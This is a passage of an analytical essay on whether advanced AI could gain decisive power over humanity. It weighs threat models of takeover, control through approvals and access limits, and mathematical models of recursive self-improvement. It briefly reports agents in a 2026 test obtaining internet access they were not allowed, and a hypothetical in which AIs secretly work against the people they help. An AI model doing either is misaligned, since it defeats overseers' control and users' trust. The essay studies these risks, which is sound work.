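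The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also illustrates the importance of scale. It took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his extraordinary intelligence. It would therefore be a mistake to expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Grace puts that mistake at a factor of about 100,000.

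This is a strong objection to the idea that one slightly superhuman system would quickly take over. It is much weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because 300 million cooperating AIs would be a society. Grace accepts that AIs would probably absorb recorded knowledge and coordinate better than people do, and says that the total amount of AI thinking is a separate empirical question. All AIs together probably could not take over the world if they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

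Access to culture also depends partly on permission. A person gains power by being hired, paid, elected or trusted, and people may deny an AI all of these. An AI whose owners keep its earnings may do brilliant work for years without accumulating any wealth. Some knowledge is also hard to get from documents, because workers pass it on by example or build it into a factory's machines.

Grace doubts that intelligence reliably defeats other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn an estimated $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ, which is useful but does not let them dominate everyone else. Differences among humans may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range, which weakens this evidence. Grace replies that human differences can be large by the standards of AI progress. Chess programs reached amateur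 level in the 1950s but did not reach world champion level until 1997. But they did eventually surpass every human, so the example is better evidence for slow progress through the human range than for a permanent limit.

**Humans with tools.** Humans would have tools to help them compete with an AI. Grace observes that an AI artist in 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human of 2022 who used an AI image generator. The same may be true of science or strategy. An independent agent would still have some advantages over a person with tools. Every part of its work can take account of the final goal, and it loses no time passing information between a human mind and a screen. Grace expects that delay to matter in rapid exchanges, but much less in large decisions, when people have time to use their tools.

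A reader of Grace's article replied that if AIs are better than humans, two AIs should beat a human working with an AI, because the human would only slow things down. This is plausible for tasks where the human contributes only thinking. But people also contribute legal authority, physical access and knowledge of what they want, which may be worth some delay. A more serious problem is that humans need tools they can trust, and in Karnofsky's scenario many of the AIs that people ask for help are secretly working against them.

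Genewein and colleagues face the same problem when they define superintelligence, because what humans can do depends on the technology they have. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it to do the task. The definition therefore compares AI with experts who have only the technology of 2010. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but an AI that opposed humans in practice would face people with the technology available at that time.

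**Headroom.** For an AI to be much better than people at a task, the task must have headroom, or room for performance above the best human level. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful child can already play it perfectly. Grace thinks there is probably a lot of headroom in general, but that it varies greatly. Applied to the four fields, Grace's examples suggest a mixed picture:

| Field | Reason to expect headroom | Reason to expect a limit |
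|---|---|---|
| Military strategy | In a contest, even a small lead over the opponent can be valuable | Both sides can improve, and chance events limit long plans |
| Human body | Faster thinking could produce ideas for treatments sooner | Thinking is not the main bottleneck in medicine |
| Energy | People may have missed better designs | People already extract energy from fuel fairly close to the limit |
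| Social science | People often reason about society by loose analogy | Better advertising soon meets better resistance |

Physics prevents an AI, like everyone else, from getting much more energy from a litre of fuel. But any limit on its ability to persuade people depends on how well they learn to resist, and they may learn too slowly.

### From capability to power

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against treating capability as power. They restated it later that year in a guide in the newsletter of the same name. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They argue that a more capable model affects society only after a long process in which companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change.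 American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

On this view, many limits on an AI's power come from outside it. An AI that kept redesigning its own software could still lack a licence, a laboratory or a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that recursive self-improvement is not central to their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. They also think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that controlling it this way does not look particularly hard.

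Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that trained teams can already get almost all the accuracy the available data allow. Alexander's point shows that a human limit need not be the limit of what is possible, but it doesn't show how far AI could surpass people. Only forecasting contests and experiments on persuasion can settle that.

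Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The strongest reply to the wider theory is that developers use their newest systems internally first. Chan and colleagues point this out, and add that outsiders might not see how much of the research these systems do. Slow adoption of AI products in hospitals and on farms would not delay this internal use. External limits on an AI's access can also fail, as in a 2026 incident when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test obtained internet access that they were not supposed to have.

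Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their ranking of AI agents into an early warning system for agents that could transform parts of the economy. In February 2026 they and several co-authors published *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Chan and colleagues cite as evidence that current systems still make mistakes that require human intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor expected to finish a book on normal technology in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

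Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion about power, but are less confident that people will keep control. They write effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η),

where c is cognitive ability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination with people and other systems, and η stands for the surroundings, including safeguards. They don't say what the function F is, so nobody can calculate P. The formula is a reminder of what an intelligence test leaves out. A brilliant system that can only write suggestions may have little power, and a mediocre one that controls a region's electricity may have a great deal. Nor are a system's official permissions a full measure of its authority, because it may have technical access it is not supposed to use, or influence over the person who makes the final decision.

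### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a more specific formula. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, divides an agent's competence into three parts:

competence = IKC + KC + C.

I is intelligence, which Luuk defines as skill at choosing correct hypotheses with a fixed amount of knowledge and computing. K is the relevant knowledge the agent can use without running new experiments or gaining new permissions. C is control, the set of actions the agent can carry out, and is close to what this argument calls access. Each is a score from 0 to 1. IKC represents discoveries, KC represents following known procedures, and C represents the direct effect of being in charge. Luuk notes that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because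 they controlled armies and budgets.

An agent with I = 0.9, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 has a competence of 0.045 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.195. Perfect intelligence would raise this only to 0.2, while doubling its control would raise it to 0.39. The formula guarantees a result like this because it is equivalent to C × (1 + K + IK). Doubling control therefore always doubles competence, while going from no intelligence to perfect intelligence can add at most 50%. Luuk describes the formula as a way of keeping accounts rather than a measured law, and it can't serve as independent evidence that control matters more than intelligence.

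**The speed-up formula.** Luuk also asks how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. In the model, an agent with selection skill β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

If two agents have skills of 0.9 and 0.1 and a tenth of the hypotheses are productive, the better agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the other with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The better agent is then about 4.8 times as fast (0.91/0.19). If half the hypotheses were productive, it would be only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing would work well too. If one in a hundred were productive, it would be 8.3 times as fast. The ratio never exceeds 0.9/0.1 = 9, however rare productive hypotheses are.

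Luuk tested the idea in 3,000 simulated searches, in which some discoveries were possible only after others. Each test took 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis finished in 9.4 units on average in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. The physical searches took about 96 times as long mostly because each physical test was assumed to take 100 times as long. Since the simulations assume that physical experiments are slow, they don't establish how slow real ones are.

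An agent with a skill of 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as one with a skill of 0.1 in the digital setting and 8.9 times as fast in the physical setting, so intelligence helped about equally in both. But the more skilled agent still needed 979 units for the physical search, while the less skilled agent finished the digital one in about 90.

Luuk then added ten steps that required slow authorisation, like a rule that several people must approve a payment. In the digital setting, the better agent's time rose from 10.5 to 51.5 units and the worse agent's from 90 to 146. Luuk concludes that such checks slow a superintelligent agent disproportionately, which is true in relative terms because the better agent's time increased almost fivefold. But it lost only about 41 units while the worse agent lost about 56, and it still finished first. The checks would help people mainly by giving them time to notice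 and intervene.

The most important assumption in Luuk's model is that intelligence never makes a test faster. Luuk calls this the model's strongest commitment and admits that a superintelligent agent might invent instruments that test several hypotheses at once, or find a quick substitute for a slow experiment. Luuk argues that someone must test the new method too, but the saving could still be large. The best agent in the physical setting needed 902 units of time, the equivalent of about nine tests. If it spent 200 units inventing a method that made each later test ten times faster, the whole search would take about 200 + 90 = 290 units. Running experiments in parallel could save more time, although some experiments depend on earlier results and others, such as studies of a drug's long-term effects, can't be hurried.

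The ceiling of 9 is also limited reassurance, because it assumes that the ordinary agent has a skill of 0.1, and nobody has measured human researchers on this scale. With a skill of 0.009 the ceiling is 100, and Luuk's simulations show gains of up to 55 times. The model also assumes that each experiment gives only a yes or a no, and it leaves out competition between agents, reusing earlier results to build new things, and discovery by reasoning alone. Luuk defends the last omission by noting that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk accepts that mathematics is an exception, but a theorem gives no control over the physical world until somebody uses it to build something.

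The model supports the limited conclusion that intelligence alone may not make progress fast where it requires slow experiments. AI research is a worrying exception because much of it is digital.

### One chain or many routes

Luuk uses the model to examine a fast catastrophe, one that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks. The route Luuk describes requires a superintelligent agent that already has the necessary knowledge or acquires it quickly, and then quickly uses it to gain control of something dangerous. Knowledge and control together must enable the agent to cause a catastrophe, and it must misuse that ability soon afterwards. Slow experiments could interrupt this process if the agent needs new physical knowledge, and independent approvals could interrupt it when the agent seeks control.

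These conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but Luuk says they are not necessary, so an accident or a slower catastrophe could still happen if one of them isn't met. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that there are many separate routes to disaster, any of which could be enough. A single detailed scenario is easy to criticise because each extra detail might be wrong, but refuting it doesn't refute the others. Sotala also thinks that an AI might need only a "major strategic advantage", enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe, rather than the ability to dominate the world. For example, an AI could wreck civilisation and destroy itself in the process without ever dominating the world. Sotala adds that a system with a few crucial abilities might be dangerous long before it was superintelligent.

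Alternative routes to an outcome raise its probability, unlike the required steps in a chain, which lower it. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But real routes are unlikely to be independent. If all three required AIs to cooperate against people, and the chance of that were 10%, the combined chance could not exceed 10%. A long list of scenarios is therefore less worrying if they share an improbable step than if each can happen without the others.

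Some of Sotala's routes avoid the steps that Luuk considers hardest. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes people giving an AI control voluntarily. They might do so for profit, under pressure from competitors, for criminal or terrorist purposes, because they believe the AI morally deserves freedom, because they are confident that it is safe, or in desperation, for example when they are close to death. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) adds that gradual and sudden gains can combine, so an AI that had slowly acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to become much more powerful.

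All of this could happen without an AI breaking through a safeguard, and perhaps without a superintelligence. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it. Such a company could formally require separate human approvals, as Luuk proposes, but these would protect people only if the approvers had the time, knowledge and nerve to refuse.

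## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Premise 2 of the argument holds that a system improves itself and that the gains compound. I. J. Good gave the classic version in 1965 (quoted in Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design an even better machine. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

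The word "unquestionably" is too strong. The better machine is harder to improve, because its designers have already made the easy improvements. Progress speeds up if the ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining research, and slows down otherwise.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. If a program's speed doubles every year, the program is about 1,000 times as fast after ten years.

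In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose a program takes a year to double its speed, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, which never add up to more than two years. The program would be 1,000 times as fast about 17 hours before the end of the second year, and in the model its speed would become infinite when that year ended.

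The difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth matters because exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's hyperbolic 2014 model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite about three days later.

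### The standard model

Most researchers who study the question adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × L^λ.

A is the level of software, which here means how much AI work a fixed set of computers can do. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β = 0, each 1% improvement takes the same effort. If β = 1 and λ = 1, that effort doubles each time the software doubles.

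While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L becomes proportional to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A ∝ A^(λ−β).

The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays constant (exponential growth) if r equals 1, and falls if r is below 1.

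Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If r = 1.5, β is 0.67 and each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and each takes 1.19 times as long.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 4th | 10th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3 months | 0.75 months | 26 months |
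| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 10.1 months | 28.5 months | 148 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r = 1.5, the waiting times never add up to more than 6/(1 − 0.79), or about 29 months, however many doublings there are. In the model, the software therefore becomes infinitely efficient after about 29 months. With r = 0.8, the software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

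No real system could follow the first curve to its limit. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so r must eventually fall below 1. A hyperbolic curve can describe a period of growth well and still be useless for predicting where the growth ends. Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

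Progress could also be fast with r below 1. If automation suddenly gave a company ten times as much research labour, and λ = 1, every time in the table would be a tenth as long. Even with r = 0.8, the thousandfold improvement would take about 15 months instead of about 12.5 years, although the pace would fall throughout. So r determines whether acceleration can sustain itself, but the size of the initial jump may matter just as much to anyone trying to keep up.

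### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each area, and measured results using earlier estimates of how fast the software had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

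The estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

Counting language papers misses relevant work in other fields. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", a design that owes much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using figures from OpenAI after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7 times a year and its staff about 2.3 times. If computing has a weight of two thirds, research inputs grew slightly more than threefold a year. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold, so r is just under 1. This method also leaves out relevant work, in this case academic research that OpenAI used.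 Academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r.

Their measures of results are no better. They had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume software progressed at a constant pace, though they think the evidence for this is weak.

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from the three areas to work out how quickly progress might accelerate. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start with the recent doubling time for training efficiency, 4.5 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

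This calculation assumes full automation and no other bottlenecks. It also uses a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect larger teams to waste some effort. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, so a lower λ mainly delays the speed-up. The conclusion would change if r were below 1, which most of the intervals allow.

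Chan and colleagues list further possible errors in the estimates of r, in both directions. Companies were rapidly adding computing power during the years covered by the data, so some apparent software progress may be due to bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and counting those would make r higher. The estimates also measure how efficiently a model can be trained, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently a model can be used. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of efficiency have similar returns.

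### What could slow the feedback loop

Diminishing returns are the best-documented obstacle. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Chip companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

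Ideas getting harder to find doesn't by itself prevent an explosion, because the standard model already includes this effect through β. The number of human researchers grows slowly, whereas AI researchers could multiply with every improvement. The examples do show that β is positive in many fields, and that Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone.

Computing power for experiments may be a bigger problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers doubled and the number of computers stayed the same, each researcher would have half as much computing power to work with.

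Ho and Whitfill consider what happens if research effort depends on both labour and computing, with computing again having a weight of two thirds. Doubling labour alone would then raise research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%. The effective value of r would fall to a third of the original estimate, so an estimate of 1.9 would become about 0.6, and all their estimates would be below 1. This is the most serious challenge to the calculation by Chan and colleagues, which used Ho and Whitfill's own estimates.

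The size of the correction depends on how well clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which labour and computing are harder to substitute for each other. With one common setting, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30 times, so a year's progress could take as little as about 12 days.

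Researchers could save computing by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they will work on large ones. Chan and colleagues say that such predictions are already possible from very small scales. However, Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the advances that help most at large scale need the most computing to find and test. A study by Gundlach and co-authors supports this. Of the 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency they accounted for between 2012 and 2023, changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, while changes that help at any scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

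Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of computers can run more of them. This solves the problem if tests on models of today's size remain informative. But if experiments must grow along with the best models, that growth cancels out the compute saved by better algorithms. Chan and colleagues think the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion in that case, but that it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way.

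**Data.** Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly let models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well for tasks whose results a computer can verify quickly and reliably, such as mathematics and programming. Much AI research has the same advantage, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. Progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory feedback, which is slower and more expensive.

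**Hard-to-automate tasks.** If people must still do a tenth of the work, and AI does the rest instantly, a project that used to take 100 days takes 10. Further improvements in the AI shorten the project only if they let it do some of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and co-authors in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this obstacle. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate, or for how long.

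A large training run can take three months or more. A company that needed a new run for every generation of AI could not produce a generation each week, however many researchers it had. It might avoid this limit by improving one model repeatedly after pre-training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

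**Parallel work.** The standard model sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that an infinite number would finish everything immediately. Ho and Whitfill reject this, because researchers must wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They add that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have had little effect on the world. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which the current level of software limits how much extra labour can help. This equation is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

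Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments more than further theory. For example, a company could randomly give some researchers more computing power than others and compare how much they discover. This would measure the value that much of the disagreement depends on.

### Two models that do not require full automation

People still do part of AI research, so two papers from autumn 2026 ask whether partial automation could be enough. Cunningham and colleagues look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computers. They describe a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. They measure the loop's strength by multiplying the effects of its steps.

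They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability. Their figures imply that doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that doubling research effort doubles efficiency once, which corresponds to an r of 1. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a 4.5-point gain in capability at least doubles effective research, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

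The actual gain appears to be smaller. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models rose by 16 points, and the company's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They add that the gain per point is probably rising, so it could have been above the average by the end of the period.

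The threshold is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, the figure Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold would be a gain of about 8% per point, and the reported 9% would exceed it. The conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well. This doesn't show that an explosion has begun, because the two papers measure research effort differently.

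Acceleration might be brief if AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI improves one so that it needs only a hundredth as much. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the other process too. Such episodes have been called "growth spurts".

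Acceleration might also be narrow, with an AI becoming extremely good at improving algorithms but not equally good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely near-term outcome, with rapid gains in software, games and mathematics and slow gains in messier fields. Narrow acceleration would weaken the argument for an unmatched opponent, because such an opponent needs expertise in all four fields of premise 4. Gains could still spread to other fields, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to learn new subjects from very few examples.

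Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard model treats AI progress as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than any leading scientist. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Each has its own return, and a self-sustaining explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

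Efficiency gains and capability gains can't replace each other. The tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the AI workforce never grows, and the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli used a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so 100 hours of such work would fall to 40 after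 one doubling and 16 after two. After removing the part of this progress due to more computing power, Tadepalli estimated a capability return of 3.45.

Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, but the four estimates Tadepalli combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

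Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, perhaps the largest obstacle, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. But it also counts superhuman skill at choosing research projects only as a gain in efficiency and never allows full automation, both of which could make an explosion look less likely. The paper doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because they ask whether the loop is strong enough now and Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued.

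Ho and Whitfill's second method, the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, and Tadepalli's return on efficiency all put the return on research close to 1. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use similar figures for staff growth and algorithmic progress. With estimates this close to 1, a small error can also switch the forecast between fading and runaway growth.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

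Thorstad argues against what philosophers call the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth in general intelligence, until machines far surpass humans and human history changes fundamentally. Some supporters imagine a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim about growth.

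Thorstad argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence, not just a demonstration that it is possible. Diminishing returns increase the need for evidence, and Thorstad finds that the leading philosophical defences don't provide enough. Bostrom, for instance, assumed that a roughly constant amount of design work had doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months. But according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, hardware kept improving because companies put more and more effort into it, and AI improved much more slowly than the hardware.

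This is a good reply to Bostrom, and it undermines any forecast that simply extends a past trend. It is less effective against the newer models, which include rising difficulty and let researchers examine whether automated labour could outgrow it. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they do not meet Thorstad's standard of proof, but they are too high to treat an explosion as a remote possibility.

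*Rebooting the singularity* defends the singularity hypothesis by separating a strong version from a weak one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety in a short time. The argument about an unmatched opponent also requires only that an AI get far enough ahead before anybody can respond, which a temporary tenfold acceleration might achieve without infinite growth.

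Progress might become very fast even without a strong feedback loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. If that continued until the two were about equal, overall research effort would suddenly start growing at the faster rate, and a century of technological progress might take less than ten years. Part of this growth comes from building more computers, so it depends on chips and electricity in a way that a purely software-driven explosion would not. The paper also predicts that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development, where experiments are slow.

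### What AI researchers expect

The models leave much open, so the views of people in the field are also useful. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had worked at one before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

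Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about runaway growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected good ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was recognising a good idea, since an AI can already produce any number of bad ones.

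Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would need breakthroughs. The company researchers had seen recent progress firsthand, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies have a financial reason to encourage that belief. Academics have their own pressures, and one professor said of academic culture that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

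We cannot tell from this sample how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% took part. They found ten of the participants through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants, and people worried about the subject may have been more willing to discuss it. The definition of an intelligence explosion that they gave participants also referred to exponential growth, so participants who agreed that one was possible did not necessarily agree that r is above 1. The interviews took place before AI agents took over most of the coding at leading companies in 2026, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

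## Measurements of self-correction and self-improvement

The formulas for an intelligence explosion assume that an AI can tell a good change from a bad one. Researchers have tested this by asking language models to correct their own answers, and later by letting programs rewrite their own code. More recently, AI companies have published figures on how much of their research is done by AI.

### Rereading and outside checks

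A model that only rereads its answer has to find any mistakes with the same knowledge that produced them. An outside check adds information, such as an error message from a program. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, describes methods of both kinds. In Self-Refine, one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. In CRITIC, the model uses a search engine and runs code before it revises.

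*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models improve their answers by reviewing them without outside help. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a set of school maths problems right at the first attempt. When it was told to look for errors and answer again, its score fell to 91.5%, and then to 89% after a second review. Some earlier papers that reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, the older GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3%.

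A little algebra explains why a good model can lose by rereading. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, b the chance that a review spoils a right answer, and c the chance that it fixes a wrong one. The new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

Reviewing answers improves a model's score only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy before review, c is the chance that it fixes a wrong answer, and b is the chance that it spoils a right one. At 95.5% accuracy, the model has to be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If a checker never rejects a right answer, b is zero and reviewing can't lower the score.

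Training can improve a model's ability to correct itself. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning to pairs of attempts. The model answers a problem, tries again without being told whether it was right, and earns extra reward if the second attempt fixes a mistake. An earlier stage of training keeps the first attempt close to the model's usual behaviour, because otherwise the model tends to give its best answer first and then not change it. Before training, a second attempt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. SCoRe still needs an outside check, in the form of an answer key, but only during training.

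The Chinese company DeepSeek got a larger effect in 2025 with R1-Zero, a model it rewarded mainly for correct final answers. During training, the model began to stop partway through long answers, reconsider and switch methods. Its score on a difficult American maths contest rose from about 16% to over 70%, although some of that gain came from better reasoning in general.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in ordinary work, the company's model Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success only if the agent clearly finished the job without needing corrections. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the copy that did the work.

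Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. That is useful because the engineers who wrote the code had missed them. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, which are the b in the formula.

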